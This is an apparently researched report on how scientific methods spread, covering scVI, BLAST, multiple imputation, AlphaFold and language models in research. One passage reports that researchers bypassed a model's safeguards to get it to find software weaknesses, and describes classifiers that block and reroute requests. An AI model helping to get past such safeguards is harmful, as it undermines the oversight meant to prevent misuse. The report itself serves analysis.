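Suppose a biologist has measured the activity of thousands of genes in each of 20,000 cells and wants to sort the cells into types. In 2018 Romain Lopez and colleagues published scVI, a free deep-learning program that helps with this. It trains a neural network to compress each cell's measurements into a few numbers while correcting for differences between batches of cells that the laboratory processed on different days. A standard clustering program can then group cells with similar numbers.

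scVI was free, but using it required a lot of knowledge. The biologist had to work in Python, a programming language, and install PyTorch, the deep-learning library scVI runs on, usually on a machine with a graphics processor and matching drivers. She had to convert her data to the right format and filter out damaged cells. She also had to choose settings, such as how many numbers to compress each cell into and how long to train, and recognise when training had gone wrong. Someone who had never programmed would probably have needed months to learn all this, or a colleague who already knew it.

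The same biologist can now describe the analysis in ordinary language. Claude Science comes with more than 60 preconfigured skills and connections to scientific databases and tools, including some for single-cell data. Its agent drafts a plan, asks permission before using new computing resources, writes the code, submits the job and retrieves the results. She can change an axis on a figure by asking. She still has to know whether the differences between batches are technical or biological, and whether a new cluster is a real cell type or a group of dying cells.

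So far, most evidence of how much time this saves comes from the developer. Anthropic reports that Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, completed genetic analyses of brain tumours in about a tenth of the time they used to take, and that his group validated the results independently. Francis was already an expert in these analyses, so his experience is better evidence of the gain per project than of L for a newcomer. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built about 20 custom skills so that the app could draft long review articles. Users who want more than the standard functions may still have a lot to learn, or at least to build.

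An example with invented figures suggests how important the learning cost, L, could be. Suppose that in 2018 a deep-learning method required an $8,000 workstation and $50,000 in staff time to learn, and gained the laboratory $6,000 per project after the cost of checking. It would have paid for itself on the 10th project. Removing only the workstation cost would bring that forward to the 9th project, while cutting only the learning cost, to $2,000, would bring it forward to the 2nd. Many small laboratories would never run ten suitable projects, but most would run two.

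Recent work in economics supports the idea that difficulty of understanding can limit how widely a method spreads. In Berkes and Gaetani's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026), fields lie at distances i from 0 to 1 from the field where an idea began. Researchers in field i understand the idea to a degree Γ(i), also between 0 and 1, and each potential user needs some minimum understanding before being able to apply it. If these minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of adopters in field i is simply Γ(i), and total adoption is

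M = ∫₀¹ Γ(i) di

For example, if understanding falls linearly from 0.9 in the field of origin to 0.1 in the most distant field, half of all potential users adopt. If better explanations raised understanding in the most distant field to 0.5, and the decline were still linear, 70 percent would adopt. In this model, making an idea easier to understand raises the ceiling on adoption, which could matter more in the long run than reaching the old ceiling sooner.

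According to Berkes and Gaetani, plain language helps distant readers but loses precision that close colleagues need, so scientists can't simply write more plainly. As a field accumulates knowledge, this loss grows and its researchers turn to more technical language. To test this, Berkes and Gaetani identified new concepts in biomedical papers in the PubMed database and measured how much the later papers using each concept differed in meaning from the papers that introduced it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than those from 1980, and concepts spread more broadly when the papers that introduced them used more common words.

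A language model could weaken this trade-off by explaining the same technical paper differently to each reader. Researchers could keep their writing precise, and a chemist could still ask what a statistical method would do for her data. Berkes and Gaetani did not test this; they studied ideas that appear in papers. They tried to account for differences between ideas, but concepts introduced in plain language may still have been easier to use for other reasons. They cite stronger evidence from a 2025 study by Mumtaz, which found that translating research into more accessible language increased its use by firms.

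### Running on somebody else's computers

Cloud delivery removes the need for installation, which could take two years for cryo-EM. It also makes improvements easier to adopt. Each owner of an ageing microscope has to pay for its own upgrade, but when a provider improves a hosted model, every customer can use the new version the same day, often by choosing a different name from a menu. A laboratory that already uses a hosted tool can therefore increase its gain per project without paying F again.

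Because one company controls every copy, it can also remove the tool from everyone at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

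The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement since then a "de facto" licensing system for AI models and notes that the administration had still not published its framework in October.

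The withdrawal probably did little harm to research, because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. A withdrawal a year after release, when laboratories had built projects around a model, would do them much more harm. Equipment-based techniques face almost no such risk, because no government could switch off every cryo-electron microscope in an evening.

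Fable 5 also came back with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests. Anthropic warned that it would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A researcher who repeated a June analysis in July with the same instructions could have received some answers from the older model.

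Biologists have met stricter limits. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. After an update in August, the system passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because requests in areas such as virology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's strongest model for the life sciences, Mythos 5.2, goes only to organisations it has vetted, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Biologists can use other capable models without this approval, but for the most capable ones, waiting for permission has become a source of delay unrelated to price or skill.

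Changes that users can't see are a worse problem for science. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, for certain customers who were using it to develop competing AI models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and it had backtracked by June 11 (Dent, 2026). Few scientists would have noticed anything, but an AI researcher comparing two models could have published a wrong result with no way to detect the cause.

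How much this matters for reproducibility depends on what the model did. If it wrote a program, other scientists can rerun the program after the model is retired, as long as the authors kept it. Claude Science saves the code, the software environment and the message history behind every figure it makes. If the model instead classified 10,000 abstracts, it was the measuring instrument, and nobody can repeat the measurement exactly without it. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, according to *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) from the software directory TrustList. Citations to a paper typically peak about three years after publication, so the model could be retired before most follow-up work begins.

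Laboratories can avoid this by downloading an open model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run. Nobody can then withdraw or quietly alter their copy. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But the laboratory has to buy the hardware, install the software and maintain both, which brings back part of F and C.

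### BLAST and multiple imputation

Free scientific software has existed for decades, and some of it spread much faster than the rest. One of the fastest was BLAST, a program that compares a DNA or protein sequence with a database of known ones and lists the closest matches. Stephen Altschul and colleagues published it in 1990, reporting that it was about ten times as fast as existing programs of comparable sensitivity. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, a US government agency, gave the program away and also ran it on its own computers. Biologists could submit sequences by e-mail in the early 1990s and later through a web page. In a 2014 *Nature* ranking of the most cited papers in any field, the original paper was twelfth, with more than 38,000 citations, and a 1997 paper on an improved version was fourteenth.

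BLAST was therefore cheap to copy and available remotely some thirty years before ChatGPT. It also had a low learning cost, because it did one thing and its output was easy to read. Each match comes with an estimate of how many equally good matches would turn up by chance:

E = K′mn × exp(−λ′S)

Here m is the length of the new sequence, n is the size of the database, S is the score of the match, and K′ and λ′ are constants that depend on the scoring system. An E of 0.00001 means a match this good would almost never arise by chance, so a biologist could judge a result in seconds. The public sequence databases, the most important complement to BLAST, were also free. Citations don't measure what share of biologists used BLAST, and they undercount its use because many people stopped citing such a routine tool.

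Multiple imputation, a statistical method for handling missing data, spread much more slowly. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed it in the 1970s and published a book on it in 1987. In a medical trial, some patients usually drop out before doctors can measure their outcome. An analyst can leave those patients out, but the results may then be biased. Multiple imputation instead fills each gap with a plausible value drawn from a statistical model, and repeats this to produce, say, m = 20 completed datasets. The analyst estimates the treatment's effect in each and averages the results. The variance of the average is

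T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average variance within the datasets and B is the variance between their estimates. B captures the extra uncertainty that comes from not knowing the missing values.

Melanie Bell and colleagues examined 77 trials that four leading medical journals published in the second half of 2013. Some outcome data were missing in 95 percent of them. Although Rubin's book had been out for 26 years, only 8 percent of the trials used multiple imputation in their main analysis, and 45 percent left out patients with missing outcomes.

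Some of that delay came from a lack of software. Free programs for multiple imputation arrived only in the late 1990s, and before then most researchers would have had to write their own. The share was also low partly because about a fifth of the trials used other statistical models that can handle missing outcomes well. But by 2013 free software had been around for over a decade, and the remaining obstacles were in the other terms of the rule. Users had to learn how to specify a model for the missing values, and they could not confirm from the data that its assumptions held. The gain may also have looked small, since journals were still publishing trials that handled missing data in easier ways.

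Both methods were free, so price can't explain the difference between them. BLAST gave biologists something they badly wanted and could use at once, whereas multiple imputation required medical researchers to learn something difficult in order to make an analysis more trustworthy. Two cases can't show which pattern is more common, so it helps to look at large numbers of scientists.

### Who adopted AI before language models

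Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, studied which scientists began publishing with AI between 1980 and 2020, in all fields of science. They counted methodological use. Their method was to match each adopter with a similar scientist who had not adopted AI and ask which characteristics distinguished the two. In a standard model of this kind, the probability that scientist A is the adopter rather than scientist B is

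1 / (1 + exp(−β(x_A − x_B)))

where x is some characteristic, such as the number of past collaborators with AI experience, and β is the weight the data give it. Anything the two scientists share, such as their field or the AI technology available at the time, drops out of the comparison.

Having worked with computer scientists or AI experts strongly predicted adoption, as did working at an institution that specialised in AI research. Links to early-career researchers also helped, perhaps because younger scientists had learned the techniques as students and brought them to senior colleagues. Access to a high-performance computing facility at the scientist's own institution made a difference in only a few fields, mainly chemistry and the medical sciences.

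Bianchini et al. think that scientists' colleagues supplied "about-knowledge", a rough idea of what AI can do for their field. This is close to the contagion account of diffusion. But that knowledge was often not enough to sustain use. Only about half of the scientists who tried AI kept using it, and those whose first project had too many computer scientists were less likely to. Bianchini et al. suggest that these teams depended on specialist skills that the other scientists never acquired. They also suspect that the available software was still too hard for non-experts.

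A *Nature* survey of more than 1,600 researchers, which Bianchini and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. Among scientists who had tried AI, 80 percent named a lack of skills or skilled researchers as an obstacle to using it more, and 70 percent named a lack of training resources, but only 35 percent named a lack of computing resources. Most scientists who had never used AI said they did not find it useful for their research, so some of them had presumably judged that g was too small.

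The publication data can't prove that colleagues caused adoption, because a scientist who already wanted to use AI would have had good reason to seek out computer scientists. The measure of computing access also misses researchers who rented computing power or bought a graphics card, so it may understate how much computing access mattered. But deep-learning software was free and computing power was available to rent well before 2020, and adoption was still closely tied to whom a scientist knew.

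Plain-language use is therefore the new mechanism. Cheap copying and cloud delivery have helped scientists since at least BLAST, although prices are now falling unusually fast and far more kinds of work can run remotely. Earlier designers also made tools easier to use, as with BLAST's web page or mutagenesis kits, but only one procedure at a time. A language model can explain many methods, suggest which one might suit a problem and write the code, which is much of the help a computer scientist colleague used to provide.

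Multiple imputation would be a good test of how much this matters. It was already free, and a language model can now write the code and explain the choices in a few minutes. If learning was the main obstacle, the share of medical trials using it should rise noticeably over the next few years. If the share hardly moves, researchers probably saw too little to gain from it or could not easily check its assumptions. In that case, a tool that lowers L will do less to spread similar methods than one would expect from the number of people using language models.

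## AlphaFold, a free prediction tool in a field built on instruments

Structural biology allows the most direct comparison between software and equipment. Since 2021, structural biologists have been able to look up free predicted shapes for almost any protein they could also study with an electron microscope or X-rays.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, typically several hundred of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Knowing this shape, called the protein's structure, helps biologists work out what the protein does and where a drug might attach to it. To determine a structure by experiment, a team has to get cells to make the protein, purify it, and either image it by cryo-EM or grow it into a crystal and record how the crystal scatters X-rays. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that this takes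 months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost at $100,000 to $300,000. Most attempts fail. Even a large American program that had streamlined the work determined structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it chose.

The order of the amino acids is much easier to find, because biologists can read it from DNA. For half a century they tried to predict a protein's shape from that order alone. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has scored these predictions out of 100, with 90 considered about as accurate as an experiment. Winning teams rarely averaged above 40 until 2018, when Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 the company released AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins, and a year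 later the free database held more than 200 million. Experimenters had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins in the five decades before.

For structural biologists, every one-off cost in the adoption rule was therefore small. F was close to zero because the predictions were on a website. As with BLAST, L was low because the tool does one thing, and each AlphaFold prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. C was also low because they already had the training, samples and access to instruments.

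The checking cost v remained. Hill and Stein cite a careful study in which scientists from Berkeley Lab and elsewhere compared about 100 predictions with experimental structures. Roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place, and the scientists concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, whereas many experimenters want to know how the shape changes when the protein binds to a drug or another protein.

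### What an experimenter does with a prediction

An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses their phases, meaning how the scattered waves line up with one another. Researchers need both to work out a protein's structure. They usually estimate the missing phases by molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a template. As a rule of thumb, at least 30 percent of the two proteins' amino-acid sequences should match. Before 2021, the method therefore worked well only if somebody had already solved the structure of a similar protein.

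Hill and Stein looked at whether AlphaFold's predictions had begun to serve as templates instead. Among X-ray structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank before the release, those with a solved relative used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often than those without. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. Depositors can also record which template they used, and about 90 percent of the teams using molecular replacement did. Among the structures with a recorded template, over half of those without a solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period, compared with about 10 percent of those with one.

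Predictions help with cryo-EM in a different way. The microscope often produces a map that is sharp in some places and blurred in others, and researchers can fit a predicted structure into the blurred parts, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind's own scientists (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). The prediction supplies the fine detail, and the map shows whether the pieces are in the right places. Scientists used this approach to reconstruct most of the nuclear pore complex, an enormous gateway into the cell nucleus, from maps too coarse to show atoms. Another team found an unknown protein in its map of a bacterial transporter and identified it by searching the AlphaFold database for a matching shape.

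In both cases the experimenters still had to make and purify the protein and collect the data. AlphaFold shortened the step from data to structure, and it helped most when no related protein structure was available. The gain g was therefore large for some projects and almost zero for others, though the price was the same for all.

### A fast rise that soon levelled off

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) measures how far AlphaFold2 had spread among experimenters. The researchers linked all 245,396 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank to their papers and counted a structure as an adoption if its paper cited AlphaFold2. By this measure, 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 were adoptions. The share was 38.7 percent for cryo-EM and 20.2 percent for X-ray crystallography.

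The overall figure is oddly low for a weighted average of the other two, given that electron microscopy now supplies nearly half of new structures. It probably includes structures without a published paper, which the figures for the two methods may leave out. The comparison between the methods is more informative. Almost 90 percent of X-ray structures in Hill and Stein's sample used molecular replacement, and most could start from the known structure of a related protein, so a prediction often added little.

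The share followed an S-shaped curve for both methods. Sun and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the data up to late 2022, about 18 months after the release, and found that it correctly predicted where the share would level off. They conclude that AlphaFold spread with unprecedented speed at first but then followed the same path as many earlier tools.

They are right about the speed, at least compared with the cases in this report. If the curve had levelled off by the end of 2024, it took less than three and a half years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, which implies a speed b above 1.25. The figure for hybrid corn in Iowa was 1.02. AlphaFold users also avoided the long wait for building work and installation that cryo-EM required.

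The fact that it followed the same path is less informative than it sounds, because contagion and falling thresholds both produce logistic curves, and so can the time it takes to finish a project. Hill and Stein report that experimenters typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data and release it to the public 5 months later. With those delays, the share would have risen gradually even if every suitable laboratory had begun using AlphaFold on the first day, so part of the S-shape may come from the length of experiments rather than from scientists' hesitation.

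The successful forecast is also encouraging evidence that early data can reveal a ceiling, but the evidence is limited because Sun and colleagues made the forecast with hindsight, for a single tool in a field with unusually good records. A tool that keeps gaining new uses would be harder to forecast.

Adoption could level off at 20 or 40 percent even if the remaining scientists are willing and well informed, because some may have little use for the tool. About a fifth of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample were of proteins whose exact sequence already had a solved structure. A chemist who wants to see another drug candidate attached to a familiar protein has little use for a prediction of that protein's shape. Adoption of hybrid corn levelled off early in the dry western states for a similar reason.

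The levelling off could also be partly an artefact of counting citations. Scientists may stop citing a tool once it becomes routine, as many did with BLAST, and some will have moved on to AlphaFold 3, which came out in 2024 with its own paper. Outside structure determination, AlphaFold2 was still spreading. *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), found that the monthly number of new papers building on it was still growing, while the numbers for other recent advances in structural biology had been flat since 2024.

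### Why citations overstate and understate use

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found nearly 41,000 papers that directly cited one of AlphaFold2's three core papers. Software that sorts citations by purpose classified about 68 percent of the citing papers as drawing on AlphaFold2 in their methods. The rest mostly mentioned it as background, and some papers that discuss it in detail come from computer scientists building rival programs. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count scientists as adopters from their first citation onwards, which they acknowledge probably exaggerates everyday use.

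Other users never appear in the citations. The institute that hosts the database asks users to cite three papers, but Hill and Stein found that only about 2 percent of papers on proteins cited any of them in 2024. They suspect that many users ignore the request. Kovalevskiy and colleagues note that the standard programs for X-ray and cryo-EM work can now import AlphaFold's predictions, often automatically, so a scientist may cite only the program. And when someone decides against an experiment after looking at a prediction, there is no paper to cite it in.

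The number of visitors to the database is far larger than any count of papers. Kovalevskiy and colleagues put it at 1.34 million by early 2024, and Semafor's *Google's biology tool 'revolutionized science'* (2025) reports that more than 3 million people had used the database by November 2025. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count about 63,000 researchers who directly built on AlphaFold2 in a paper's methods, or roughly one for every 48 database users. With CRISPR, one in nine scientists who ordered the tool later published with it. The larger gap for AlphaFold is unsurprising, since visiting a web page takes less commitment than ordering a plasmid, and the visitors presumably include many students.

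| Measure of use | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who have used the database | More than 3 million by November 2025 | Semafor |
| Researchers using AlphaFold2 in the methods of a paper that cites it directly | About 63,000 | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| New experimental structures whose paper cites AlphaFold2 | 20.5% in 2024 | Sun and colleagues |
| X-ray structures with no solved relative that used an AlphaFold template | Over 50% by early 2024 | Hill and Stein |
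| Papers on proteins that cite a core AlphaFold paper | About 2% in 2024 | Hill and Stein |

AlphaFold can look nearly universal or marginal, depending on the row. The template records are the best evidence of methodological use because depositors name the template they worked from, but they cover only one use by one group of scientists.

### Who adopted first

The database is free everywhere, yet scientists in rich countries began publishing with AlphaFold sooner. The median low-income country produced its first AlphaFold-related paper about 21 months after the median high-income country. Some of that delay arises because some countries publish fewer papers than others. If 1 percent of life-science papers use AlphaFold, a country that publishes 200 life-science papers a year will wait six months on average for its first AlphaFold paper, and one that publishes 20 will wait five years.

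A fairer measure is the share of each country's life-science papers that mention AlphaFold or cite one of its main papers. Between 2019 and 2025, that share was about 1.7 percent in Germany, 1.6 percent in Britain, 1.3 percent in the United States, 0.7 percent in China, 0.6 percent in India, 0.4 percent in Brazil and 0.1 percent in Nigeria. Countries also differ in how much of their biology concerns proteins, so willingness to adopt doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that removing F did not remove the advantage of having laboratories, trained staff and collaborators.

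Access itself seems to have spread more evenly. More than a third of the database's users are in low- and middle-income countries, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026), which reports figures from Google executives. That group includes China, India and Brazil, so the figure is weak evidence of access in the poorest countries.

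Highly cited structural biologists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research, according to Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (2026), which compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after the tool arrived. With the mutagenesis kits of the 1990s, by contrast, scientists of middling status adopted first. The two findings may be compatible, because the kit study recorded who started using a product, while Yu measured successful use. There was a similar difference with CRISPR between ordering the tool and succeeding with it.

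Yu also found that papers on protein structures had more experienced lead authors, on average, after AlphaFold2 arrived. This is a little surprising, since links to early-career researchers had predicted the adoption of earlier AI methods. Experienced scientists may be better at choosing problems where a prediction helps, or they may have had more unfinished projects to use AlphaFold2 on.

*AI-qualizing Science* reports that lower-ranked universities produced a larger share of the most prominent papers on proteins after AlphaFold's release. Their share rose by as much as five percentage points in two years, with no such rise in fields unrelated to proteins. A free tool could plausibly help these universities most, because they had been less able to afford the experiments, even if the most-cited scientists within each university were the most likely to adopt it. However, a university's share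 of prominent papers measures results rather than adoption, and it can rise because other universities have turned to different subjects.

### As many experiments as before

Hill and Stein found little change in the number of protein structures determined by experiment after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. One would expect fewer experiments if a free prediction could replace a $100,000 experiment, and one might expect more if it made experiments easier. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and work on the Covid-19 virus, and the rate after the release was indistinguishable from the earlier rate or perhaps slightly higher. Scientists had collected the data for over 60 percent of the latest structures after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. The leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at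 about the same rate.

Hill and Stein offer two explanations for why the experiments continued. One is that experiments provide information that predictions lack, such as how a protein looks with a drug attached. The other is that structural biologists, many of them tenured, prefer to keep doing what they are good at. The journals' continued interest is some evidence for the first explanation, though editors and reviewers may share the field's habits.

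AlphaFold2's adopters look much more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not, and that their structures tended to be more novel. Adopters of other recent advances also submitted more, but by a smaller margin.

The apparent conflict arises partly because adopters produce a minority of all structures. If their share is 20.5 percent, as in 2024, and AlphaFold increases their output by 47 percent, then without it they would have produced 20.5/1.47, or 13.9, structures for every 20.5 they produce now. The field's total would have been 93.4 instead of 100, so AlphaFold would have raised it by about 7 percent. The effect would have been smaller in the earlier years that make up most of Hill and Stein's period after the release, when fewer scientists had adopted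 AlphaFold. A rise of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in deposits.

The true effect on the total could easily be less than 7 percent. Laboratories that were already growing, or had better equipment, may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched adopters with similar researchers but say they can't rule this out. Adopters may also reduce other laboratories' output. Microscope sessions, X-ray beam time and grants are limited, so a laboratory that solves structures faster may take instrument time and funding that another would have used. In that case, AlphaFold could make each adopter more productive but add little to the total until the field acquires more instruments.

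A count of structures also doesn't measure how hard they were to solve. Sun and colleagues found that X-ray structures in papers citing AlphaFold2 scored worse on a standard measure of quality. The difference disappeared when they compared structures based on equally detailed data, which suggests that adopters were attempting more difficult proteins. Solving the same number of harder structures would be a gain in output, but the count would not show it.

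### Disagreement over which proteins experimenters chose

Hill and Stein found little sign that experimenters responded to AlphaFold by turning from proteins it predicted well to the rest. The average confidence score of the proteins experimenters chose fell by only one point after the release, although scores typically vary by more than ten points between proteins. However, they report that Qian (2026), looking within narrow classes of protein, found that structural biologists did move away from proteins with scores above 90, especially those that few other scientists needed.

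Both findings could be right. Suppose experimenters divide their work equally between two classes of protein with average scores of 95 and 80, so the overall average is 87.5. If they then choose slightly less well-predicted proteins in each class, the averages might fall to 93 and 78. But if the first class also grows to 63 percent of their work, the overall average stays at about 87.5. Hill and Stein would see no change, while Qian would see a shift in both classes.

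Mohnen and Gans got a different result when they compared how research changed for proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well and for those it predicts badly, using data on 530,495 proteins. Relative to proteins it can't usefully predict, those it predicts well along their whole length had a 41 percent rise in total deposits and a 64 percent rise in follow-up structures of already solved proteins. Many of these follow-ups showed the protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule, details that AlphaFold2 tends to miss. Like the adopters' advantage, the 41 percent is a difference between groups, not the increase in deposits across the whole field.

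Structures of previously unsolved proteins did not rise in their data, and structures from new protein families became less common. Sun and colleagues disagree. They found that the share of first-of-their-kind structures, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Sun and colleagues count the end of a decline as an effect, while Mohnen and Gans look for a rise compared with badly predicted proteins. But the baseline probably can't explain the whole disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found that the decline stopped mainly among proteins with confident predictions, where Mohnen and Gans saw no increase in first structures.

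Sun and colleagues assume that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and they acknowledge that laboratories reopening after the pandemic could have affected their result. Papers that didn't cite AlphaFold2 showed no clear change in trend, which supports their finding. However, scientists have most reason to use AlphaFold2 on unfamiliar proteins, so the papers citing it would probably be more novel even if it had not changed anyone's choice of protein. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold2 has led experimenters to study less familiar proteins.

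### More biology, but no more drug research yet

The clearest effects so far are among scientists who use protein structures but don't determine them. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 well-documented proteins. About 8 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so a prediction added little for them, while the rest gained a predicted structure almost at once. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, research on the proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster after 2021.

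They modelled the expected number of papers about protein i in year t, leaving out papers that report structures, as

exp(α + λUᵢ + τₜ + κₜUᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is 1 for a protein with no earlier structure and 0 otherwise. λ accounts for scientists having always written less about such proteins, and τₜ accounts for yearly changes that affect all proteins. The effect of interest is κₜ, the additional change for proteins that had just gained a structure. An average value of 0.201, for example, means exp(0.201) − 1, or 22 percent more papers than the earlier pattern would imply.

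The average increase after the release was 16 to 25 percent, depending on how papers that cover several proteins are counted, and the increase reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Papers about newly predicted proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers about the others, which supports the idea that the predictions caused the increase. Using different data and methods, Sun and colleagues also found that papers drawing on structural knowledge shifted towards genes whose proteins had no experimental structure.

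One of the papers in Hill and Stein's data shows how this can happen. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold provided a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The team used it to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, then tested the idea in the laboratory.

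The increase is relative to proteins with earlier structures, so AlphaFold may have changed what scientists studied more than how much they produced. Proteins with earlier structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the two groups shared the literature roughly equally. If the split went from 50:50 to 55:45 in favour of the newly predicted proteins, the ratio between them would rise by 22 percent with no additional papers. Yu's results fit this possibility, since structural biologists published no more papers after AlphaFold2 than before, although their new projects received 10 percent more citations.

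Hill and Stein found no comparable increase in early drug research. ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test whether a candidate drug binds to a protein, showed no significant shift towards newly predicted proteins up to 2024. The estimate is imprecise, partly because such experiments involve only about 1 percent of the proteins in the study. Drug companies also keep much of this work private, so they could have begun testing these proteins without the tests appearing in the data.

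A shortage of suitable proteins is probably not the reason. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them. But before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Scientists had often gathered that evidence for well-studied proteins by the time they determined the structure, but for many newly predicted proteins they got the structure first and are only now gathering the evidence. The number of papers linking these proteins to disease began to rise noticeably around 2023.

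## How many scientists use language models, and how much published research depends on them

Language models have many more potential users than AlphaFold, which serves one part of biology, because almost any scientist who reads, writes or analyses data could find some use for them. Their use is also harder to measure, because a chemist who uses ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph or fix a script usually leaves no sign of it in the published paper.

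One approach is to count papers that name the technology. *This Time Is Different* (2026) does this for generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or code, and for two older kinds. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in data, and natural language processing covers methods for analysing text. The study draws on 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024 and assigns a paper to one of these waves if its title or abstract contains a term from that wave's list. It then fits each wave to the formula

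papers in year t = a × rᵗ

where a is the number of papers in the starting year and r is the factor by which the number grows each year. The doubling times in the table follow from the growth rates.

| Wave | Starting years tried | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning | 1995–2005 | 12.5–18.1% | 4.2–5.9 years |
| Natural language processing | 1995–2005 | 19.4–20.8% | 3.7–3.9 years |
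| Generative AI | 2010–2018 | 33.3–69.2% | 1.3–2.4 years |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of years. The fits for deep learning begin between 1995 and 2005, long before it became popular, so a decade or more of slow growth lowers its average. The fits for generative AI begin in 2010 or later. Comparing peak growth rates seems fairer. Over three-year periods, growth peaked at about 90 percent a year for generative AI, 50 percent for deep learning and 40 percent for natural language processing. Generative AI is still well ahead, but its lead is smaller than in the table.

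*This Time Is Different* calls this speed unprecedented, which may be true of AI in science but isn't true of new methods in general. Early in an S-curve, the share of users grows each year by a factor r of about exp(b), so b is roughly ln(r). The fitted growth of generative AI corresponds to a b of 0.29 to 0.53, and its peak growth to 0.64. Hybrid corn in Iowa had a b of 1.02, and AlphaFold's spread among experimenters implied one above 1.25. However, the fits for generative AI include several years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Papers naming ready-made tools like ChatGPT must have multiplied much faster than the average, since there were almost none before then.

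### Papers about ChatGPT and papers that use it

The word lists are a bigger problem than the dates. A single term, "neural networks", accounts for 95 percent of the deep-learning papers, although scientists were using neural networks long before anyone described them as deep learning. A paper about students cheating with ChatGPT counts towards generative AI just as one that uses ChatGPT to classify thousands of court records does.

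Most of the generative AI papers don't mention a ready-made tool. Of the 113,450 papers, 84,367 mention an algorithm by name, such as self-attention (a mechanism inside language models), while only 16,674 mention a tool, such as ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion. So the rapid growth in the table is mostly growth in technical papers, many presumably written by people who build or adapt models.

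The tool papers are more useful for studying diffusion because they should show what happens when AI no longer requires programming. They are spread more evenly across fields than the algorithm papers. *This Time Is Different* measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every field has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if one field has them all. The coefficient was 0.451 for tool papers and 0.656 for algorithm papers, with the two older waves in between.

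Tool papers also seem to need fewer specialists. Only 19.8 percent had an author affiliated with computer science, compared with 37.6 percent of algorithm papers, 37.4 percent of deep-learning papers and 47.4 percent of papers on natural language processing. Tool papers had an average of 3.05 authors, compared with 4.32 for algorithm papers. Within each field, the typical tool paper had no more authors than the typical algorithm paper, so the mix of fields doesn't fully explain the difference in team size.

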